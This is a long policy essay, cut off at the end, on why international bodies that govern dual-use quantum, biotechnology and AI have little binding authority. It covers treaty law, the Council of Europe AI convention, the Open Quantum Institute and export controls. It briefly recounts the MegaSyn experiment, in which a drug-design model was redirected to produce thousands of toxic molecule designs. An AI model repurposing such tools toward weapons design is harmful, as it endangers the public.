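# Fragmented international governance of dual-use emerging technologies: why non-binding convening platforms have limited authority

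## Dual-use technologies and the bodies that discuss them

A dual-use technology serves both civilian or beneficial purposes and military or harmful ones. Uranium enrichment is a long-standing example, because the plant that makes fuel for a reactor can also make material for a bomb. The term now also covers three newer fields: quantum technology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Quantum technology controls single atoms, electrons or particles of light to compute, communicate or measure. Biotechnology reads, edits and writes the genetic material of living things.

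Governments, companies and scientists discuss the risks of all three in many international bodies. A few rest on treaties and can impose obligations on states. Most are convening platforms, whose main power is to bring governments, companies and experts together and publish what they say or agree.

### A narrow and a broad meaning

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Arms control specialists still use it in roughly that way, for technologies with both civilian and military uses. So do officials who run export controls, the national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Writers on technology and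 society often use the term more broadly, for anything with a good intended use and a harmful use that its developers did not intend. A deepfake used for fraud is dual-use only in this broader sense.

In the European Union, the narrow meaning has the force of law. Regulation 2021/821, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need authorisation to send anything on its main list out of the Union. But the regulation also goes beyond the narrow meaning by requiring authorisation for surveillance tools that are likely to serve internal repression, which is not a military use.

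The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found in mid-2024 that governments had reached no multilateral agreement on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied the term to general-purpose models that might help people develop biological weapons or exploit software flaws. The EU's AI Act did not apply the term to AI models.

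### Why the harmful use stays attached to the useful one

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is one or the other. Quantum computers are well suited to simulating molecules because molecules obey the same quantum rules. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists chemistry and logistics among the fields that stand to benefit.

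The same machine threatens public-key cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet. RSA, a common version, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is impractically slow for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could recover them with a procedure that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose quantum computer that can run the chemistry but not the factoring, because the two tasks differ in software, not hardware. The risk exists even before such a machine is built because, as Krelina points out, an intelligence service can copy encrypted messages now and store them until it can read them.

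Even within chemistry, a single tool can have both uses. Walker-Munro (2025), in *Moving beyond “dual use”*, notes that a simulation that predicts molecular structures for an antibiotic could also give another state a route to a chemical or biological weapon.

In biotechnology, DNA synthesis is a plainer case of dual use. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) states that synthesis has revolutionised the life sciences and that its misuse could seriously threaten public health. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025), a policy memo on weapons of mass destruction, reports that synthetic biology delivered an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 66 days after scientists published the virus's genome. That speed depended on open access to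 the genome. A blanket ban on ordering pathogen DNA would hinder weapon-makers, but it would also stop many vaccine laboratories.

With AI, beneficial and harmful uses can differ in little more than what a model is told to search for. Vestergaard recounts an experiment with MegaSyn, a generative model for designing drugs. Such a tool needs to predict toxicity so that its users can avoid it. The experimenters searched for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours they had designs for 40,000, including nerve agents. Making a nerve agent also takes ingredients, equipment and a laboratory, so the number of designs is little indication of how close anyone came to a weapon. The experiment does show why a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous capability, since a drug-design tool needs to recognise poisons to work well.

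Krelina concludes that attempts to fully separate military and civilian quantum development are likely to fail, and the biological and AI examples suggest the same for those fields. A government therefore cannot ban the harmful version of such a technology without losing the useful one. It has to find out how people are using the technology by examining laboratories, order books and computer logs, many of them in other countries.

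### The dispute over the label in quantum technology

The label "dual-use" is meant to help regulators identify which research needs closer scrutiny. Walker-Munro, an Australian legal scholar who studies how universities protect sensitive research, objects to the concept itself because the label cannot do this when every branch of a field has a military use. On a loose enough definition, according to Walker-Munro, even a toaster qualifies. In quantum technology, every sub-field has some possible use in intelligence, security or defence, so the label covers the whole field.

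The paper also finds that the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan all define the term differently, so their thresholds, reporting duties and enforcement priorities also differ. Some export rules cover quantum computers with a level of performance that no one can yet achieve and perhaps no one ever will. Controls that depend on proof of a danger such as code-breaking come too late if they are introduced only once that danger is obvious to everyone.

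This is a strong case against using the label to sort research, but a weaker one against using it as a legal category. *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) records that the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU have all put quantum technologies on their dual-use control lists. A control list can work without a theory of dual use because it needs only a description of the device and a threshold, though a badly chosen threshold will still restrict the wrong devices.

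The most useful replacement that Walker-Munro considers comes from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, a monitor has to see more before being satisfied, and when the technology is deeply built in, a state reveals more by letting the monitor look. Agreements are hard to reach on a technology with both properties, because the inspection that would reassure a rival would also expose secrets to it.

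Walker-Munro also suggests a graded response to risk, with university committees reviewing sensitive projects as they do in Germany, and a larger role for international standards bodies. Walker-Munro acknowledges a weakness in relying on standards bodies, since rules without "teeth" are highly unlikely to change how people behave when a technology is widely available. Most of the bodies now discussing quantum technology, biotechnology and AI have no power to enforce rules.

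### Who sits in these bodies, who pays and what they can issue

A treaty organisation is a type of intergovernmental organisation that states create by agreement, govern through delegates and fund through regular contributions. It is the type most likely to hold real powers. The Centre for Future Generations gives two examples that enforce weapons treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemicals. Both can send inspectors, but none of the three younger fields has an organisation with its own inspectors. Krelina finds that quantum technology lacks dedicated institutions even to assess its effects on peace and security.

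UN processes use the UN's existing membership and staff. In some, states negotiate, as in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In others, the Secretary-General picks experts, as with the 2023 High-level Advisory Body on AI. A scientific panel and a global dialogue have since followed that body. UN budgets and voluntary contributions fund these processes, which usually produce reports or recommendations. The main exception is the Security Council, whose Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups.

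An informal club of states, such as the Australia Group, has no treaty. Only officials of the participating governments sit in it, and those governments bear the costs. By the Australia Group's own account, 15 countries and the European Commission first met in Brussels in June 1985 to see how export controls might better prevent the spread of chemical weapons, and they added biological agents in the early 1990s. Today 42 countries and the EU take part. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, all of them belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons and regard the group as a practical way to uphold those bans. The group issues common control lists and, as NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* notes, works by consensus. The WTO describes it as an informal arrangement with no legally binding obligations.

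The Wassenaar Arrangement does similar work for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It began in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42, according to a statement by the head of its secretariat (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2026). Members report sales and refusals to one another twice a year, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes as part of a voluntary regime.

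An informal group's control list can become binding when lawmakers adopt it. The EU's control list draws on internationally agreed controls, according to EUR-Lex, so a company in Lyon may need a licence to export a device that officials have agreed to list. That obligation comes from EU law, however, and applies only to those subject to it. The need for consensus also limits what these groups can do. Russia obstructed updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement after 2022, and the United States and its allies turned to coordinated national controls, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis reported in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026).

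Multistakeholder initiatives bring together companies, scientists or civil society, with or without governments, and sponsors often fund them. One example is the Open Quantum Institute, a forum for access to quantum computing that is supported by the bank UBS and hosted by the physics laboratory CERN. CERN describes itself as an intergovernmental organisation in its *OQI Framework Agreement*, but it runs experiments and has no regulatory power to pass on to the institute.

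A private foundation needs no government involvement. A founder registers it, a board runs it and donors fund it. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation* lists IBBIS among Swiss foundations. IBBIS offers tools for screening DNA orders, but companies can decline to use them.

Standards bodies are the least familiar of these organisations and perhaps the easiest to underrate. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental organisation whose members are the national standards bodies of 173 countries. These members nominate experts to draft the standards in technical committees. The experts often cover their own expenses, which favours people whose employers are willing to pay. ISO is funded by members' subscriptions and sales of its standards, and its published accounts differ on which matters more.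 ISO describes its standards as voluntary.

In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had a newly formed joint committee on quantum technologies, according to ANSI's *Make an Impact on Quantum Technologies* (2024). At its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, which ITnation covered in *Insights from the IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standardization Meeting* (2025), the committee agreed to revise a vocabulary for quantum computing, begin work on test methods and draft a technical report on how quantum signals travel through fibre, air and water. This work does not limit what anyone may do with a quantum computer, but states still care about the results. Krelina reports disputes inside ISO and the International Telecommunication Union over protocols for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys, and expects that standards could become a strategic battleground.

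| Kind of body | Example | Field | Founded | Legal form | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | OPCW | Chemistry, the nearest neighbour of biotechnology | 1997 | Intergovernmental organisation under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection findings, decisions |
| UN process | High-level Advisory Body on AI | AI | 2023; finished its work in 2024 | Expert group that the Secretary-General appointed | Reports, recommendations |
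| Informal club of states | Australia Group | Biotechnology and chemistry | 1985 | Informal arrangement without a treaty | Common control lists |
| Multistakeholder initiative | Open Quantum Institute | Quantum | 2024 | Initiative under CERN's roof for a pilot phase | Use cases, teaching material, a forum |
| Private foundation | IBBIS | Biotechnology | 2024 | Swiss foundation | Screening tools, advice |
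| Standards body | IEC/ISO joint committee on quantum technologies | Quantum | 2024 | Committee of two non-governmental organisations | Voluntary standards, vocabularies, technical reports |

Of these six, only the OPCW can itself oblige a government to do anything. People inside convening platforms are well aware of this problem. In the World Economic Forum article *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world*, Schive and Banin write that voluntary codes and advisory boards help but cannot replace global rules. They cite a declaration on the military use of AI that 58 states had endorsed, which they judge insufficient because it is not binding. This is their opinion of what such texts can do, and the article does not test it.

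National law could fill the gap, but often no such law exists. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* cites an index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use biological research.

Most of these bodies cannot oblige anyone to act, so their advice may change nothing until a legislature takes it up. This lack of authority may also be the only reason rival governments and companies take part.

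## What makes an international rule binding

An international rule usually binds a state because that state has agreed to it. No world legislature can pass laws over a government's objection, so the authority that most convening platforms lack has to come from governments, which mostly grant it by treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for treaties between states. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and an outside state can take on a duty under the treaty only by accepting it in writing. A companion text, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), covers treaties that involve bodies such as the European Union and also recognises the "consensual nature of treaties".

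A rule can sometimes bind states that did not specifically agree to it. A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, a practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including those that had no vote on it, although they all accepted the Council's power to issue such orders when they joined.

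Whether an international document is binding depends on whether the governments intended to create legal obligations. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever its title. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) notes that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that want to avoid an obligation therefore tend to say so in the text. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, specifies that it cannot be registered with the UN as a treaty, and a 1992 statement on forests has "Non-Legally Binding" in its title.

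### From adoption to entry into force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how long it can take to establish a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording at the end of negotiations. It normally requires the consent of all the states that took part, or a two-thirds vote at an international conference. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024, but adoption did not yet oblige any government to follow the convention's rules.

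The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but this one also requires ratification. Until it ratifies, a signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join. The United Kingdom signed on the first day but has not ratified, so it does not yet have to report on its use of AI or offer anyone a remedy under the convention.

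A state ratifies the treaty by giving its official keeper, here the Council's Secretary General, a document recording the state's consent to be bound. In many countries the government first needs parliament's approval, which can delay ratification for years. The main duties begin only once enough states have ratified. Until then, a state that has ratified must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

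A treaty binds its parties once it enters into force. They must then perform it in good faith, a principle known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), and they cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to perform it. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met.

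In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, none of them in the EU, five other states and the EU itself. Only the EU had ratified, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council member states. No further ratification had come to light by early December, so it is not in force. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states. Even if these came before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

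### Obligation, precision and delegation

A treaty in force may still demand very little. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, proposed three scales for measuring how law-like an international arrangement is: obligation, precision and delegation.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. If a state breaks a binding rule, an injured state can make a legal claim and seek reparation, but if the rule is non-binding, it can only protest and apply political pressure. Drafters can weaken an obligation in many ways without removing it. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Members of the International Monetary Fund promise only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

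Precision is the degree to which a rule specifies what someone must do. A ban on driving faster than 50 miles per hour is precise, while a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reckless. A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 may slow down more for a "drive slowly" sign than for a speed limit of 55. But vagueness is usually a bigger problem in international affairs than in domestic law, because the state whose conduct is in question often interprets the rule itself. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for instance, commits its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and a government can claim to be doing so for decades.

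Delegation means giving a third party the power to interpret, monitor or enforce a rule. It is strongest when a court can issue binding judgments, and very weak when the parties only meet to bargain and can reject any proposal.

An agreement can be strong on one scale and weak on another. Abbott and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no legal authority. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but its commitments were general and no independent body applied them. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but not binding.

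The scales also interact. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade". That phrase is very vague, but the Act is still hard law because courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase means. Precision can even be used to limit delegation, a tension that *The Concept of International Delegation* also points out. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime so that the judges would have less to decide.

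### How the AI convention came to be so general

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had called for a binding instrument on AI that would address all stakeholders and include mechanisms to ensure its implementation. The negotiators settled for a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion in applying them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this option to a feasibility study from December 2020. The arguments for it were that detailed duties might be premature, that states would be more willing to join a general text, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

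According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study based partly on interviews, the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States had no vote, but everyone wanted it to sign. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with each state free to opt out. US negotiators would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because the Biden administration had little legal power over private AI and Congress was still debating the matter. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the US position, which largely prevailed.

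The two sides swapped roles on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to prevent governments that disrespect human rights from joining while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this, and the United States gave way. Each side thus secured the exemption that mattered most to it. Sixty-eight civil society and industry groups took part as observers, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concluded that protections weakened as the talks went on.

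### What parties would have to do

The text the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature contains real duties. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to protect privacy and equality, ensure accountability for harm, and provide adequate transparency and oversight. If an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person should be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to an authority. Parties must also have measures to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

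How much the treaty requires of a state depends largely on the words "adopt or maintain". In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that a state may meet its obligations with laws it already has, and that non-binding administrative measures can also count. The report is a guide to the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation, but a government that wants to do little could cite it in support.

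The convention is looser still on companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks but can choose how, and must declare its choice. The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell describes most private-sector activity as exempt, which is a slight overstatement because a party that ignored companies altogether would be in breach. But one party could regulate its AI companies closely and another could rely on companies' promises, and both would comply.

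The security exemptions matter even more for a dual-use technology. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report states that a dual-use AI system remains covered insofar as its intended use is unrelated to national security. The same image-recognition model could therefore be covered when a city council uses it but not when an intelligence service does.

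A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have joined, would oversee implementation. Each party would report to it within two years and periodically after that. The conference could make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text, but it would have no inspectors and could not impose penalties. Parties in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and neither side could compel the other to go to court. Domestic oversight is stronger, because each party must have an independent body with the powers and resources to monitor compliance.

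### The convention beside a declaration and a statute

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit issued the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement on the risks of advanced AI and the need to cooperate on them. Domestic statutes are at the other extreme. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a US law that caps emissions of a particular pollutant. The table applies their scales to these two texts and to the AI convention before and after its entry into force.

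| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None in law | Low | None |
| AI convention in December 2026 | Signatories must not defeat its purpose | Low | None in operation |
| AI convention once in force | High for its parties, with wide exemptions | Low | Low between states; independent oversight at home |
| US statute capping a pollutant | High for US residents | High | High, to courts and agencies |

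For now, the convention is much closer to the declaration than to the statute. Entry into force would sharply raise its obligation but would not make its wording more precise. Abbott and colleagues classified an earlier Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities, as having the same combination of high obligation, low precision and low delegation.

Stoyanova argues that abstract wording need not mean weak duties. The convention requires consistency with human rights law, which has its own substantive content, and the convention's principles could in turn guide how human rights standards develop. The European Court of Human Rights already draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could give the AI principles more definite meaning, much as US courts did with the Sherman Act. This argument is good for the Council's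 46 members, which are subject to that court, but weaker for Canada, Japan and the United States, which are not.

### Binding, enforced and effective

A rule is binding if those it applies to have a legal duty to follow it, whether or not anyone makes them. It is enforced if someone penalizes those who break it. It is effective if it changes what people do. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition because otherwise nobody could test whether more law-like rules lead to more compliance.

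States enforce rules against each other mostly through self-help. A state injured by a breach can demand reparation, suspend trade concessions or cut off aid, within legal limits. This works fairly well in trade, where the injured state can withdraw a benefit of similar value. It works badly for the AI convention, because if a government's software wrongly denies benefits to its own residents, other governments usually lose nothing and have little reason to retaliate. A treaty is still binding when enforcement is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its parties are legally obliged to obey it.

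Some rules work without being binding or enforced. Companies follow many technical standards because they expect others to do so and want their products to be compatible. But a binding rule can have perfect compliance and no effect if it requires only what its parties already do.

The EU's ratification of the AI convention may be an example. Hoxtell reports that EU officials negotiated knowing that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, and the EU has since declared that it will implement the convention's rules on private companies through that act. The only ratification so far therefore adds little to what companies in the EU already had to do. The convention could change more in countries without an AI law. Hoxtell thinks it may particularly appeal to them because it offers guidance without heavy administrative costs.

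## Quantum technology: open forums and national export controls

Quantum technology has no treaty like the Council of Europe's AI convention, either in force or awaiting ratifications. Governments discuss it in open forums, where participants take on no obligation to limit how they use quantum computers. The binding rules are national export controls, which apply only to people who want to send the technology abroad.

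### How the Open Quantum Institute came about

The Open Quantum Institute (OQI) grew out of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to spot scientific breakthroughs early and prepare diplomats for them. According to the Open Quantum Institute's *Our journey*, GESDA explored 42 emerging topics and identified quantum computing as one that needed international cooperation. A task force then designed the institute between December 2020 and October 2022. *Open Quantum Institute (OQI)*, lecture slides by Kammerlander, an adviser to the institute, names Microsoft's Matthias Troyer as one of its two chairs. The slides also list 21 diplomatic missions in Geneva that were involved, including those of the United States, India and Pakistan, but not those of China or Russia.

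According to GESDA's *Open Quantum Institute*, the foundation designs projects, secures money for their early years, and then hands them over to partners with the means to build them up. In October 2023, GESDA announced that CERN would host the Open Quantum Institute (OQI) for a three-year pilot from March 2024, with UBS as lead sponsor (GESDA, 2023). GESDA still co-chairs the Advisory Committee and leads the diplomatic work.

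UBS's chief risk officer, Christian Bluhm, welcomed the link with the UN's development goals but also said openly that he hoped a network in the field would help the bank "move fast when the technology reaches a mature state". This is an ordinary motive for sponsoring research, but it fits a little awkwardly with the Open Quantum Institute's charter, which promises participation free from corporate or national agendas.

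### What joining OQI involves

Under CERN's *Open Quantum Institute Framework Agreement*, an organisation joins OQI through a contract with CERN, represented by the head of CERN's IT department. OQI does not sign contracts in its own name. The contract is legally binding, which is unusual for a non-binding forum, but its duties concern only how the parties work together.

Companies, universities, charities, intergovernmental organisations and countries can take part if they are recognised for excellence in a relevant field, and CERN considers anyone else case by case. Members appoint at least one expert and work on at least one of OQI's four aims. These are to develop uses of quantum computing that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, provide access to quantum computers over the internet, train people, and offer a neutral forum for talks on governance. Partners promise substantial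 resources, such as free computing time or mentoring. In return, they may use the logo, receive feedback from users of their machines and sit on the Advisory Committee. Individuals can become "Friends", who endorse OQI's values and tell others about it.

A typical recruit to CERN's Open Quantum Institute is Qilimanjaro, a quantum computing company that joined in late 2025. In its press release, published by The Quantum Insider as *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN’s Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access* (2025), the company offers cloud access to its machines and help with teaching.

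CERN alone decides whom to admit as a partner, on the Advisory Committee's recommendation. OQI's coordinator and four activity leaders decide on members and Friends. The committee has 35 members, including several ambassadors and senior quantum researchers from Google and Microsoft, and its job is to give "strategic input", according to the Open Quantum Institute's *OQI Advisory Committee*. The agreement does not give members a vote on policy.

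A member can easily leave by giving three months' notice in a registered letter, though it must still finish projects it has already signed up to. If a member breaks the agreement, CERN can end it after a written warning and a reasonable chance to fix the breach. Three arbitrators in Geneva would settle any dispute the parties could not resolve themselves, but the agreement excludes most claims for damages.

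Only one clause deals with military use, and it requires anyone who uses knowledge or results belonging to CERN to do so for non-military purposes. It does not cover a company's own technology, so a manufacturer could lend a machine to an OQI project on antibiotics and sell the same model to a defence ministry without breaching the clause.

The agreement lasts only as long as CERN hosts OQI, plus the time needed to finish projects. CERN (2024) expected the pilot to lay the foundation for a next phase. The Open Quantum Institute's *OQI Advisory Committee Online Meeting* (2026) allots 15 minutes in February to evaluating the pilot and preparing what follows. No decision on a host or a budget beyond December 2026 had come to light by 5 December. With its future this uncertain, OQI is poorly placed to ask governments for lasting commitments.

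### The May 2026 conference

The Open Quantum Institute's diplomatic work has consisted mostly of briefings. Its *Switching on multilateral anticipation* describes three sessions called Quantum Unplugged, where diplomats in Geneva could learn about quantum computing without jargon. Eight missions took part in May 2025, 40 that October and 20 in February 2026.

The Quantum Diplomacy in Action conference, which GESDA and OQI held in Geneva on 6 May 2026, was supposed to go further. According to the programme, GESDA's *Quantum Diplomacy in Action Conference* (2026), it would move "from discussion to action" with proposals that governments could implement. In the morning, speakers from Mexico, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were to present their national approaches. China was included even though it had no part in designing OQI and is a main target of Western export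 controls. The afternoon had four roundtables, one of them on security and dual use, with experts from IBM, the UN's disarmament research institute and several think tanks. The programme left an hour at the end for concrete next steps.

The published results are thin. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics sent two representatives, and their account, IUPAP (2026), lists shared concerns about how to reconcile national security with open science, avoid a "quantum divide" between countries with and without the technology, and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. It records no commitment by any government. IE University, whose Giaccomo Ugarelli also attended, published one specific proposal, his suggestion to bring governments, industry, academia and civil society together to find the "minimum common denominator" that all could accept. This is a sensible first step,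 but it only calls for another meeting.

GESDA planned to publish the conference's recommendations in a report at its summit on 14 October. *KI und Geschwindigkeitsrekorde der Wissenschaft auf dem Prüfstand* (2026), a Swiss news agency story in Südostschweiz, describes a summit centred on AI and mentions quantum computing among GESDA's earlier initiatives. By early December, no government was known to have publicly adopted a recommendation from the conference.

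### The World Economic Forum's principles and network

The World Economic Forum began working on quantum governance before OQI existed. Its *Quantum Computing Governance Principles* (2022) set out core values, such as the common good, transparency and "non-maleficence" (avoiding harm), and more specific principles on access to hardware, cybersecurity, privacy and standards. In 2024 the Forum added a blueprint for governments drawing up national quantum strategies. Its Quantum Economy Network gives officials, companies and researchers a place to compare plans.

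The Forum is a non-profit foundation under Swiss law, not an international organisation in the sense that the UN is. Klaus Schwab founded it in 1971, and it relies largely on fees from companies. Switzerland recognised it as an international body in 2015, which settled its standing in Switzerland but gave it no power over other governments or the companies that attend. The quantum principles create no legal duties, and the Forum has no procedure for checking whether anyone follows them, so a company that endorses non-maleficence and then sells a code-breaking machine would risk damage to its reputation at most.

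### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works, and why it stalled

Export controls on dual-use goods have traditionally started from the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. Experts from the participating states propose an item and describe it technically, usually with a performance threshold. Once all the states have agreed to the item and a government has written it into national law, that government's licensing office decides each export application. The arrangement cannot approve or forbid a sale, and one member may grant a licence for a product after another has refused one.

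Under this design, each member can veto changes to the list, but not another member's laws. This mattered once Russia was obstructing updates. The Quantum Insider reports that since 2024 the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and others have built quantum controls that are largely harmonised but legally separate. They could do so without leaving the arrangement or breaking its rules.

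Russia's veto is only part of the explanation. The Clingendael Institute's *The future of export controls on quantum technologies*, written for a Dutch audience, cites the stalemate in the multilateral regimes, China's rapid technological rise, and "unprecedented unilateral action" by the United States since 2018. China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it has had no say over the old list or the new controls. A working consensus would have made the new rules more uniform, but the United States might well have acted alone anyway.

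### Matching controls outside the arrangement

The US Commerce Department's September 2024 rule shows how governments can align their separate export control laws. It required licences for quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits if their error rate in a basic two-qubit operation was low enough, and it covered larger machines even at higher error rates. It also controlled related equipment and know-how. Exporters could sell without individual licences to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This exemption gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the American thresholds, although no treaty required them to.

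MERICS (2024), a report by a Berlin institute that studies China, notes that the Chinese company Origin Quantum had used German equipment to build its quantum computer. It also notes that other European countries had recently added quantum technologies to their dual-use export control lists. The EU added quantum items to its common list in 2025.

These rules are legally binding, and an exporter who ships a listed machine without a licence can be prosecuted. But they may not achieve their purpose. MERICS points out that technology-specific controls are harder to design when nobody yet knows which approach to quantum computing will win. An article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* adds that the young industry has no established supply chains or choke points, whereas in semiconductors a few suppliers can hold up production for everyone else. The controls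 may even help the competitor they are aimed at. WiredGov's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) argues that they are speeding up domestic production in China, and pictures technicians in Hefei assembling the ultra-cold refrigerators that many quantum computers need.

The same article in The Regulatory Review argues that the national security exceptions in world trade rules allow a state to restrict quantum exports because of military uses that are still only potential. This gives governments wide discretion but creates uncertainty for researchers who collaborate across borders.

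Export controls restrict who can obtain a quantum computer from abroad, but they do not limit what a state does with one it has built itself. Most of the governments with the strictest controls have large quantum programmes of their own. Neither the forums nor the export laws would stop an intelligence service from using its country's first code-breaking quantum computer.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they must do | Who decides | What follows a breach |
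|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQI | Organisations that sign with CERN, plus individual supporters | Contribute expertise or resources to shared projects | CERN and OQI's coordinators | CERN can end the agreement after a warning |
| World Economic Forum's quantum work | Officials, companies, researchers | Nothing in law | The Forum | Embarrassment at most |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Carry out the common list through national law, as a political commitment | All participants, by consensus | Diplomatic pressure |
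| National export controls | Exporters subject to that country's law | Obtain a licence for listed items | The national licensing office | Legal penalties |

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

Events at the end of 2026 tested all these arrangements on the best-known danger of quantum computing, codebreaking. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects information with mathematical problems about grids of points in very many dimensions. One of the company's internal AI models had found the results, which mattered because new standards for resisting quantum computers rely on lattices.

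Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers hope an attacker will need. The attack would still require a large quantum computer.

Specialists reacted within days. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards of this type. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent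 Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026).

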